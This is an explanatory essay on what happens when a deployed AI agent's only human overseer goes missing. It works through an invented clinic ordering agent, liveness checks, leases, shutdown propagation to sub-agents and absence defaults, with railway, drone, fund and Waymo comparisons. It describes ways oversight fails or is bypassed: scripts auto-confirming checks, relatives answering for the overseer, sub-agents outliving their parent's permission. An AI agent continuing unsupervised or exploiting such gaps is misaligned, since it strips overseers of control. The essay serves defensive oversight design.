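# When oversight of a deployed AI system rests on one irreplaceable person

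## What a lone overseer does and how one goes missing

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over time, such as buying things, writing and deleting files or deploying software, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An organisation that runs an agent usually appoints a human overseer, who watches it, decides what it may do and can stop it. Sometimes the overseer is a single person without a deputy, so every safeguard that relies on a human depends on that person being awake, well and still employed. Managers have long worried about losing a key person, an employee whose loss would seriously harm an organisation because nobody else can do the work. An ordinary key person's work stops when they disappear, but an agent keeps working after its overseer is gone.

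In an invented example, a small clinic uses an agent to order its supplies. The agent places 40 orders a day, seven days a week. It may spend up to $4,000 a day without approval, but it sends any order above $500 to its one overseer to approve. Only she has the administrator login, so nobody else can change those limits or switch the agent off.

### The four things she supplies

An overseer supplies attention, authority, shutdown ability and knowledge of the system. Attention means noticing what the agent does. Authority is the recognised right to give it instructions, approve its actions or order it stopped. Shutdown ability means having the credentials and access to stop it and knowing which processes to end. Knowledge of the system is whatever else she has learnt about it, such as what a normal week of orders looks like and which products the agent tends to confuse. She can lose any one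 of these and keep the others, though they look like a single thing while one person holds all four.

Attention is the easiest to lose. After three months of sensible orders, she approves $900 worth of gloves from her phone while standing in a queue, without opening the request. She still has her authority, login and knowledge. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and stop noticing when things go wrong.

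Suppose the clinic dismisses her on a Friday and nobody cancels her login until Tuesday. For four days she can still stop the agent, and she understands it better than anyone, but she has no right to touch it. The clinic's owner has every right to order the agent stopped but doesn't have a password.

An overseer can lose the ability to shut an agent down while everything else still works. If the phone that generates her login codes breaks, she can see the agent ordering the wrong syringes, but all she can do is call the supplier. A user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had a similar problem when she could not stop it from her phone while it deleted her email.

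Knowledge is the hardest to hand over. A colleague who covers for her may have the login, written authority and time to watch the screen, and still mistakenly cancel the September order of flu vaccine because it is ten times the usual size. As Passi and Singh point out, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

They list four components of their own, which are knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They leave out authority, treating it instead as a resource that the deploying organisation owes the user, along with time and training. That is reasonable while the overseer is at her desk and nobody questions her right to intervene. Once she is gone, authority is the first thing a stand-in lacks, and somebody has to grant it, so it should be listed as a separate component.

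### How long she is gone

An overseer who works 40 hours a week is on duty for 24% of the week's 168 hours, or 22% of the year's hours if she takes four weeks of annual leave. Even if she answers her phone in every waking hour, sixteen hours a day, every day, a third of the time is uncovered. If the clinic's agent spreads its 280 weekly orders evenly round the clock, it places about 213 of them outside her 40 working hours.

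Unavailability here means that the overseer is unable, for any reason, to act in time, and how much time they have depends on the agent. A six-hour flight matters a great deal if the agent can empty an account in a minute, but hardly at all if it is buying next month's printer paper.

| Kind of unavailability | Typical causes | What the clinic's agent can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Sleep, a flight, minor surgery | In 12 hours, about 20 orders and up to $4,000, or $8,000 if the gap runs past midnight and the daily limit resets |
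| Weeks | Illness, injury | In three weeks, 840 orders and up to $84,000 |
| Permanent | Resignation, dismissal, death | Up to $1.46 million a year, until the money or the credentials run out |
| Contested | Impairment, coercion | Orders of any size that she approves |

The last row differs from the others because the overseer is still replying, promptly and from the right account. But she has a concussion or early dementia, or somebody is standing over her. A person who may be present but is unfit to decide is usually said to be incapacitated. A coerced overseer has sound judgement but isn't free to act on it. In both cases, other people must conclude that her decisions should not count, and she may disagree with them. This is also the costliest case in the table, because a compromised overseer can approve amounts above the agent's $4,000 limit, which still holds when she is absent.

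Unless the absence is on the calendar, as a flight is, nobody knows at the start which row applies. On the first evening, a nap, a stroke and a sudden resignation all leave an approval request unanswered.

An agent is orphaned when the person responsible for it leaves permanently and it keeps running with working credentials. *Control 3.6*, a practitioners' guide for administrators of Microsoft's agent tools, uses the term more widely, for any agent that has no assigned owner or that people have abandoned or stopped maintaining. Its remedy includes checking agents' owners against the list of people who left in the previous 90 days, then reassigning, archiving or deleting each agent found. Some corporate systems automatically pass responsibility to the leaver's manager. The clinic has no such system, and the person who left was the only one who would have run the check.

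Someone is usually still accountable for an orphaned agent. The clinic owes its suppliers the money whether or not anyone was watching the agent. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes a further case, in which there is no practical way to trace an agent's actions to any legally accountable person or institution. This can happen, for example, when a creator who meant to monitor the agent dies or disappears. A sole trader whose agent runs on a rented server is much closer to this case than the clinic is.

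### How common the arrangement is

Published figures approach this question indirectly, through how long agents run without a human and how well companies know which agents they have.

The most detailed data on run length come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws partly on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers timed each turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, stops with a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

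That is short compared with a night's sleep, but the measurements cover only interactive sessions, in which somebody had just typed an instruction, so they would miss an agent that runs on a schedule, like the clinic's. They are also nearly a year old, and models have improved a lot since, so the longest runs today are probably longer. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users average 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

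In the February data, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that it need not mean weaker oversight. That seems right while the overseer is there, but experienced users are moving towards the style that copes worse with their absence. When she is away, the $900 order that needs her approval sits in the queue until somebody answers, whereas an agent that she only watches carries on because nobody interrupts it.

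The same researchers sampled 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This is an upper bound because the classifier sometimes found a human where there was none, so at least a quarter of the actions had no human involved. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but nearly half the sample was software work, where people can test their work and undo mistakes more easily than in most fields.

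Companies' knowledge of their own agents looks incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practice, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% of all respondents had done so more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their view of what was running.

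Half of the respondents who found one stray agent therefore later found more. The Alliance's headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents slightly overstates this, because a discovered agent is no longer unknown. Token Security, which sells tools for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Only 21% in that survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents, a less publicised figure that matters more when a lone overseer leaves. In a separate Alliance survey, which the vendor Oasis Security commissioned, 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, according to Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released*.

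*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports another Alliance survey from January 2026, with 228 respondents and sponsored by Aembit, which sells access management for agents. Agents operate under a human user's identity in 31% of organisations and under shared accounts in 43%, and many organisations do both. If the clinic's agent logs in as its overseer, closing her account when she leaves stops the orders, perhaps halfway through one. An agent on a shared account would keep placing orders after she left, with nobody overseeing it. Only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access.

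In the survey behind Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 9% reported no clear owner of agent access, and 15% were unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. More often, several departments share the job. The article therefore overstates the gap when it answers its title with "At most companies, nobody knows". Tracing an agent to a particular human is harder. In Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of about 285 professionals that Strata sponsored, 28% could do so in every environment. A company could list every agent, name an owner for each, and still depend on one irreplaceable person to oversee them all.

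### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

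Together, the two articles cover the overseer's attention, authority, knowledge and ability to shut the system down. Neither contains a rule for the overseer's absence, such as a requirement for a deputy, a handover, or specific behaviour from a system whose overseer does not answer. They do cover the case where a deployer cannot reach the provider to report a serious incident. They set a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Otherwise, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

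A lawyer could argue that the duty exists by implication. Article 14 covers the whole time a system is in use, and a deployer whose only overseer has died no longer has anyone assigned. On that reading, the deployer is in breach until it appoints a successor. A regulator could enforce that, but the staff would still have no password. The closest thing to a safeguard that works without her is in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The clinic's $4,000 limit would be one, provided the agent cannot change it.

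These duties do not apply yet. Under amendments in force since 27 July 2026 (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Systems already in use before those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

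Many agents will remain outside the rules even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act does not define an agent and that an agent's legal position depends on its domain, its actions and whose rights those actions affect. The paper classes an agent that screens CVs as high-risk, but one that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. A clinic in Lisbon with the same ordering agent and lone overseer would probably have no obligations under either article, now or in 2028.

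## How an AI system can tell that its overseer is gone

An unanswered approval request does not always mean that the overseer is gone. She may have read it and assumed that silence would count as a yes, she may have overlooked it, or her phone may have stopped receiving notifications. In each case, the agent has the same evidence as it would if she were dead.

At the clinic silence approves nothing, so the large orders wait. The smaller ones continue, and nobody knows whether anyone is watching them.

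### Slow or dead

Engineers who build systems out of many computers have the same problem when one program, or process, waits for a message from another and nothing arrives. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) examines the case where nobody can assume anything about timing. In it, a group of processes must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1. Every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, and the processes have no synchronised clocks. A process therefore cannot tell whether another has stopped or is only running very slowly.

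"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that when messages and processes can be arbitrarily slow, no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group reaches a decision if even one process may stop without warning. The proof starts from a state in which either decision is still possible and shows that a badly timed delay can always keep the group undecided. Roughly, the other processes cannot tell whether a silent process is slow or has stopped, so they can neither safely proceed without it nor safely wait for it.

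The theorem excludes timeouts by assumption. A timeout is a set period after which one side treats the other as gone, and it makes sense only if we know roughly how long a reply should take. Fischer and colleagues concluded that practical systems need more realistic assumptions about timing. We can make some for human overseers, since a healthy person seldom sleeps for more than half a day. But people also go hiking and lose their phones, so any timeout will sometimes be wrong. A short timeout stops the agent while the overseer is at the dentist, but making it long enough to avoid such mistakes leaves the agent running for days after she dies.

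In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg assumed that such mistakes would happen and studied how much harm they do. Their failure detector keeps a list of processes that it suspects have crashed, and the list may be wrong. They judged a detector on completeness, which requires it to eventually suspect every crashed process, and on accuracy, which limits its false suspicions. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can suspect every process to be complete or none to be accurate. They proved that processes can reach agreement even if the detector never stops making mistakes, provided that most of the processes work and that, from some point on, at least one working process is never suspected.

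In one failure-detection scheme, each process regularly sends the others an "is-alive" message. If a message is late, the others add the sender to their lists of suspected failures. If the message then arrives, they remove the sender and allow it more time in future. Extending the deadline this way for a human overseer would be a mistake, because the more often the overseer answered late, the longer the agent could run unwatched.

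The clinic can learn more from Chandra and Toueg's comparison of their scheme with Isis, an earlier software toolkit. Isis shut down any process that missed its timeout, even a healthy one. To avoid shutting down healthy processes, it needed a timeout of more than ten seconds, close to the worst delay its designers expected. In Chandra and Toueg's scheme, a false alarm only delays work, so they could set the timeout near the average delay. The clinic can likewise use a short timeout if a missed check only holds new orders until the overseer taps a button, but it should wait much longer if a missed check cancels her login and gives her job to somebody else.

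### Asking for a sign of life

A liveness check is a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, which shows that a person or machine is still there. Several recent designs use heartbeats to keep track of AI agents. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their state to a server, has the server mark an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a signal, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of cooperating agents for smart homes, waits for two missed heartbeats in a row, with a default setting of 60 seconds.

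The *ASP* specification relies on missing signals because nobody can count on a failed agent to report its own failure. Similarly, an overseer who has had a stroke will not log herself as absent. The specification counts any message from the agent as a heartbeat, but not messages about the agent from anyone else. Under the same rule at the clinic, each approval the overseer gives would count as a sign of life, but a receptionist's remark that she looked fine that morning would not.

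A heartbeat shows only that something is still sending it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* therefore treats agents that have hung, or that an attacker controls, separately from silent ones, because they may go on reporting normally. An overseer can likewise seem present after she is gone if her email sends automatic replies, a script presses "confirm" every noon, or her teenage son can unlock her phone and respond for her.

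### How many misses to allow

Suppose the agent sends the overseer one check a day, and she misses 5% of them because she is driving or her battery is flat. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so missing Monday's check makes her no more likely to miss Tuesday's. The chance of missing any particular *k* checks in a row is then $0.05^k$, and multiplying by 365 gives roughly the number of false stops in a year.

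| Misses in a row before the agent stops | False stops a year | Longest time unsupervised | Most the agent can spend in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1 day | $8,000 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2 days | $12,000 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3 days | $16,000 |

The multiplication counts overlapping runs of misses twice, so it slightly overstates the lower two rows. The last two columns assume that she disappears just after answering a check. The $4,000 limit resets at midnight, so one day from noon to noon allows $8,000. Each extra miss adds a day and another $4,000.

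The best row depends on what a false stop costs. If each one wastes $300 of staff time, waiting for two misses instead of one saves about $5,200 a year and adds up to $4,000 of unsupervised spending on the rare occasion when the overseer really disappears, so the second miss is clearly worth waiting for. Waiting for a third saves only another $260 a year. If all the extra spending were wasted, that would save money overall only if overseers vanished less than about once in 15 years. Most of the orders would probably be sensible, which favours waiting a little longer, but an agent that could do $400,000 of damage in a day should stop sooner.

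Checking more often probably prevents fewer false stops than the formula predicts, because misses are less likely to be independent when the checks are closer together. With two checks a day and a stop after two misses, the longest gap is still one day, and the formula gives about 1.8 false stops a year, compared with 18 for a single daily check. But a phone that is flat at noon may well still be flat at midnight, when its owner is probably asleep.

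A two-week holiday violates the assumption that misses are independent. Under that assumption, the chance of her missing a given run of 14 checks would be $0.05^{14}$, or less than one in a billion billion, but it happens every summer. The holiday triggers a stop under every row of the table, so the clinic that chose three misses and expected one false stop in about 20 years gets at least one a year. To keep the agent running through the holiday, the clinic would have to allow 14 misses and stop at the fifteenth, by which time the agent could have spent $64,000.

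The 5% average can also mislead. It amounts to about 18 missed checks a year, and the holiday alone could account for 14 of them. The overseer may miss only about four checks in the other fifty weeks, in which case two missed checks in a row in November are much stronger evidence of trouble than the formula implies.

She could prevent the false stop by announcing the holiday in advance and switching the checks off, but if she died on the second day, her death would go undetected until the checks resumed. It would be safer to stop the agent for the fortnight or have somebody else answer the checks, though a lone overseer can only do the first.

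### A very long timeout

Google offers a liveness check for ordinary users' accounts. Its tool tracks a user's sign-ins, recorded activity, use of Gmail and check-ins from Android phones, according to *About Inactive Account Manager*. The user sets a waiting period, from 3 to 18 months according to the Digital Death Directory's *Google* page. If all of these signals stop for that long, Google notifies up to ten people the user has chosen and, if the user wished, lets them download selected data. The user can also choose an automatic Gmail reply or deletion of the account, according to Google's *Updating our inactive account policies*.

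Google waits and warns the user before it carries out the plan. In one trial with a three-month period, it began sending warnings by email and text message a month before the deadline and repeated them several times. It wrote to the trusted contact two days after the deadline. The contact must then prove their identity with a code sent to a phone number the user supplied.

The long wait fits Chandra and Toueg's reasoning about serious mistakes, since a user who comes back from a long expedition cannot make a contact forget what they have read. The same wait would be far too long for the clinic, whose agent could spend about $360,000 in three months.

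Using several signals reduces false alarms, because somebody who never opens Gmail may still carry an Android phone. It probably also makes some deaths harder to detect, for example when a widower keeps his wife's phone charged and reads her email. The contacts are another weak point, because Google doesn't notify them when the user names them. A contact may learn of the role only when it begins, and will be unable to collect the data if the phone number on file is out of date.

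*WAKE* (2026), an open proposal for personal agents whose owners die, starts in a similar way. After a period of inactivity set by the owner, the agent tries to reach the owner directly, then through other channels, then through emergency contacts. A human verifier chosen by the owner must confirm the death before the agent carries out any instructions left for after it. This is sensible because a verifier can check in person, but the process then depends on a second person who may also be unavailable.

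### The weight on the pedal

Railways had to deal with absent operators long before software companies did. A dead man's device stops a train unless the driver keeps holding a control in position. On Sydney's Tangara trains, the driver had to either keep a handle twisted or hold a foot pedal in a middle position. Too much or too little pressure on the pedal would apply the emergency brake.

On 31 January 2003 a Tangara passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, accelerated at full power and overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The driver and six passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after departure. The train had a deadman pedal, which was meant to stop it if the driver's foot came off the pedal. The driver weighed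 about 118 kg. When volunteers of similar build pretended to be unconscious, in a simulator and later on a real train, the weight of their legs was enough to hold the pedal in place. A railway instructor had reported this flaw in a memo in November 1988, the year the trains entered service.

Some drivers defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. The investigators checked 29 other cars and found matching wear marks in every one, although maintenance workers may have made some. Drivers also hung bags on the handle or wrapped elastic bands round it. Some had complained that using the device caused injuries such as repetitive strain, so convenience was probably not the only motive. An overseer who finds a presence check painful or tedious has the same reason to bypass it.

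The dead man's pedal detects pressure, and its designers took pressure to mean that a conscious driver was there. A clinic makes the same assumption if it treats an open login session as proof that somebody is at the desk. The browser stays logged in even if the person using it collapses.

Some railways use a vigilance device, called an alerter in the US, in place of a dead man's pedal or alongside one. It detects changes in the controls instead of steady pressure. Under the US regulatory definition, reproduced by OMB.report, an alerter monitors how the driver moves certain controls. If nothing changes for a set time, it sets off lights and sounds, and if the driver still does not respond, it applies the brakes. The Tangaras had no vigilance device, and according to an expert report for the official inquiry, the type already fitted to some other trains in the state would have prevented the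 accident.

Even so, the NSW Ministry of Transport did not consider vigilance devices a complete substitute. Only the more advanced ones could wait, warn and brake in under 60 seconds, and a train might reach a dangerous speed sooner. A liveness check on an AI agent has the same limitation. An hourly check won't stop an agent that does its damage in a minute, so the clinic needs its spending limit to contain the harm an agent can do between checks.

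Alerters can also fail when the driver responds without thinking. The US Federal Railroad Administration describes a 1990 collision between two freight trains at Sugar Valley, Georgia (Federal Register, 2012). The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that one of the drivers was probably distracted or briefly asleep, and that he could have cancelled the alarm by reflex while asleep. After another collision, in Kansas in 1997, the board asked for a "cognitive" alerter that nobody could reset by reflex. The safety magazine ISHN reports that the board has also found that an alerter's timer can restart after actions that don't show the driver is engaged.

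Repeated alarms may help. In 2005, two trains collided head-on at Anding, Mississippi, killing four crew members. One train had run for four minutes after passing a warning signal. It had no alerter, but the board estimated that one would have sounded four or five times, and thought it unlikely that the engineer could have cancelled every alarm without becoming more alert. That seems right for five alarms in four minutes, but it is weak evidence that one daily check would work over three months. The clinic's overseer already approves $900 glove orders without opening them, and she would soon confirm a daily "Are you there?" just as automatically.

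The clinic could build something closer to a cognitive alerter. Once a day the agent would show her its latest orders with a harmless dummy order among them and ask her to pick out the dummy. She would fail if she tapped the screen half asleep, and her son would fail if he answered on her phone. The test would take her a minute or two, and she would fail it more often than she misses a simple prompt, so the clinic would have to recalculate its table. A run of wrong answers might also be an early sign of concussion or dementia, though formally declaring her unfit would require more evidence.

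Under the federal rule for American passenger trains, which CustomsMobile reproduces, if the alerter or dead man's control fails during a journey, a second qualified person must ride in the cab or the engineer must stay in constant contact with another crew member until the next terminal. Both options use a second person to replace the device, and a clinic with one overseer has no equivalent person.

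### Permissions that expire

When a check goes unanswered, the system can raise an alarm so that somebody stops the agent. Alternatively, the clinic can give the agent a lease, which is engineers' term for a permission that expires unless the overseer renews it. A dead man's pedal works like a very short lease, because the driver continually renews the train's permission to move by holding the pedal down.

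Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced the idea in *Leases* to solve a problem with shared files. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file from a central server, but somebody else may change the original. The server therefore grants the workstation a lease of, for example, ten seconds, during which nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows changes again, without having to find out what went wrong.

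In the later Andrew file system, by contrast, the server notified workstations whenever a file changed. If the connection to a workstation broke, the server still let the change go ahead, and the workstation could miss the notice and go on using the old version. Workstations checked for changes themselves only every ten minutes.

An alarm about a missing overseer has several such weak points. The monitor must be running, the message must get through, somebody must read it, and that person must be able to stop the agent. If each of these works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the alarm fails to stop the agent nearly one time in five. Under a lease, the same failures leave the agent stopped, because nobody has to act for it to stop. A lease is therefore safer than an alarm when the agent would do more harm by carrying on than by stopping. Stopping can still do harm, since the clinic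 may run out of vaccine. What the agent should do once its lease expires is a separate decision.

Short leases added little load in Gray and Cheriton's tests. A ten-second term cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of what constant checking produced, and the server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. The comparison with a human overseer is weaker here, because a computer renews a lease as reliably the thousandth time as the first. A person who must renew every hour will soon do it by reflex or write a script to do it for her. She may also get tired of renewing and set the term to a year, which makes the lease an ordinary permission again.

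Leases also depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the workstation may use a lease that has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. The clinic should therefore have its payment system check the expiry time and refuse late orders, so that the cutoff does not depend on the agent's clock or its willingness to stop. In *HearthNet*, a coordinating agent likewise rejects any command with an expired lease, and an agent that has crashed and restarted must request a new authorisation before it can continue.

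### Agents that start other agents

One overseer's absence can affect many agents, because an agent may start others to do parts of its work. The clinic's agent might start one sub-agent to compare glove prices and another to negotiate with a supplier, and the second might start a third to translate emails. If the overseer disappears and only the main agent stops, the sub-agents may keep working.

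*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes two controls for orphaned agents. The coordinating agent can pass a shutdown signal to its sub-agents, which pass it to theirs. Every agent can also have a limited lifespan, so that an orphaned one ends without a signal. The report further suggests caps on the number of agents and on the resources they use.

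The two controls make up for each other's weaknesses. A shutdown signal is fast, but it will not reach a sub-agent that has lost its connection. That sub-agent will still stop when its lifespan ends, though this may take hours.

Lifespans work only if a sub-agent cannot outlive the permission it came from. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes this a formal rule. Each permission names a resource, an operation, a set of conditions and a time limit. When an agent passes a permission on, the new time limit must satisfy

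$$\tau_{i+1} \leq \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the time limit of the agent that grants the permission and $\tau_{i+1}$ is that of the agent that receives it. If the clinic's overseer has renewed the main agent's permission until noon on Tuesday, a sub-agent that starts at eleven can have an hour at most, and so can anything that it starts in turn. The rule also limits what a thief can do with a stolen permission.

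The order of shutdown matters as well. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, retiring an agent deletes its authority, so nothing can run as that agent again. It also retires every agent below it, starting with the deepest, so none is left running without its parent. Even then, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out, a stopped agent may have unfinished requests to outside services or may have given credentials to others. For example, the clinic could shut down its negotiating agent and still receive 5,000 syringes because the agent had sent the order a second earlier.

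Some systems keep running by default when the user's program disconnects. In *Prime Agent* (2026), the user can reconnect to a session later to inspect it or give it new instructions. This is useful for long overnight jobs, but the session continues in the same way whether the user is away temporarily or has died.

Short time limits don't solve this by themselves. The clinic's main agent could renew its sub-agents' permissions every hour while a scheduled script renewed the main agent's every day. No permission would last longer than 24 hours, yet all the agents could run for years after the overseer's death. A renewal somewhere in the chain has to require something that only a living, attentive person can supply.

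## What the system does while nobody answers

An absence default is the behaviour an organisation chooses in advance for an agent whose overseer does not answer. The clinic never chose one, but its approval rule serves the same function. Large orders wait for the overseer and small ones go through, whether she is briefly away or has died. The agent's behaviour in her absence is a side effect of a rule written to prevent expensive mistakes.

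Developers publish little about what their agents do when nobody answers. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about AI agents. Forty clearly showed how the system controls the agent's use of tools, but only six clearly showed where the agent must stop for a check, and two showed how to recover from a wrong action. The researchers favoured documents with plenty of technical detail, so ordinary documentation is probably less detailed, though some developers will have controls they don't describe publicly. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

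### Five possible defaults

| Default | What it protects | What it costs | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Money, data and anything else the agent could damage | Work stays half done, and people who rely on it go without | Jobs that can wait, such as market research |
| Finish the current step, then pause | Records that a sudden halt would leave inconsistent | A long step continues unwatched | Payments, file transfers, software updates |
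| Continue with reversible or pre-approved actions only | Essential services | Somebody must write the list and keep it current | Routine supplies, standard replies to customers |
| Move to a safe state, then stop | People and property nearby | The agent abandons its task and must reach safety unaided | Vehicles, aircraft, industrial plant |
| Carry on as before | The agent's full output | Mistakes pile up until somebody notices | Low-stakes jobs with firm limits |

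Stopping at once is the simplest option, but it can leave things worse than finishing the job or never starting it. Suppose the clinic's agent finds cheaper gloves and cancels the existing order, but its permission expires before it places the new one. The clinic now has no gloves on the way. Finishing the current step would avoid this, as long as the clinic counts the cancellation and the replacement as one step. Database engineers call such an all-or-nothing unit a transaction. The steps also have to be short, because an agent moving ten years of patient records to a new system could spend nine hours finishing a single step.

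Reversible actions can be undone only for a limited time, and only if somebody is there to do it. If the supplier takes back unopened goods for seven days, every order is reversible on the day the agent places it, but an overseer who comes back after ten days can no longer return anything ordered in the first three. This default therefore protects less the longer the absence lasts.

Pre-approved actions don't have that problem, since a person has already agreed to them, but her approval can become outdated. A list from March that allows the usual quantity of flu vaccine will block the September order, which is ten times as large.

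### When a drone loses its link

Drone makers have to think about absence defaults because radio links fail. Many consumer drones let the owner choose before take-off whether the aircraft will hover, land where it is or fly home if it loses contact. None of these is safe everywhere. Hovering drains the battery, the drone may be over a lake when it lands, and a crane may block the straight line home. A predictable default can be more useful than a clever one, because air traffic controllers need to know a large drone's planned route in advance to keep other aircraft out of the way.

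Many military drones have no useful default. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that most unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the link to their operator. It concludes that the future requires machines that can find a target and choose how to strike it by themselves.

The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, limited what semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms could do if communications failed or degraded. The weapon could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but it was not to select and attack new ones itself.

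The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that sentence but keeps much of its content in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, a weapon intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further input from its operator, and if the link to the operator is down, it can only break off.

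Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 edition, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area is new and rules out weapons without bounds in time and geography. Scharre also notes that the department loosened the policy by no longer requiring people to be on site with certain supervised defensive weapons, where they could shut down a malfunctioning one by hand. Without people on site, operators depend more heavily on the link.

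The 2023 edition also rejects inaction as the safest course. It requires designers to minimise the consequences of failures, including those caused by degraded communications and jamming, but adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A missile-defence battery that shut down whenever it lost radio contact would endanger the soldiers it protects.

In war, the enemy may also cause the overseer's absence. Jamming a drone's signal disables the drone if it is designed to stop when it loses contact, or leaves it unsupervised if it is designed to carry on. The clinic has a milder version of this problem, because someone who wants to stop its agent or have it run unsupervised may only need to steal the overseer's phone.

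On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update of the directive within 90 days. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about the risks of a rapid update, and asked how the department would reduce them if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

### When a fund loses its managers

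Investment funds have a default closer to what the clinic needs. Investors in a private equity fund commit their money for years because they trust a few named managers, so the fund's contract often contains a key-person clause. If enough of those managers die, leave or stop giving the fund their time, the fund has to suspend new investments until the investors approve replacements or vote to lift the suspension. It can usually still complete deals it has already signed, support the companies it owns and pay its bills. If the investors don't agree within a set period, often about six months, the suspension typically becomes permanent.

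The clause restricts new commitments but not existing ones, whereas the clinic uses a $500 limit. The clinic's agent may therefore buy a $400 gadget that nobody there has used, but it has to hold the $900 glove order it places every month. A fund's lawyer would allow the glove order and hold the gadget, which seems the better rule for an absence.

The comparison fails because the clinic lacks two advantages that a fund has. A fund makes only a handful of investments a year, so its investors can take months to decide without much harm. It also has other staff who can look after the existing investments and tell the investors that a manager has gone.

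### The cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, told the state's utilities regulator that it had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases, though, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. This caused little trouble for most of the afternoon. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down, so some cars stood at dark junctions until a remote worker answered. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

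The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some because of ordinary congestion or other drivers. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, or 4% of the stops, which fits Waymo's figure. SFCTA probably counted stops as cars when it reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which cannot be right if only 829 were in the area.

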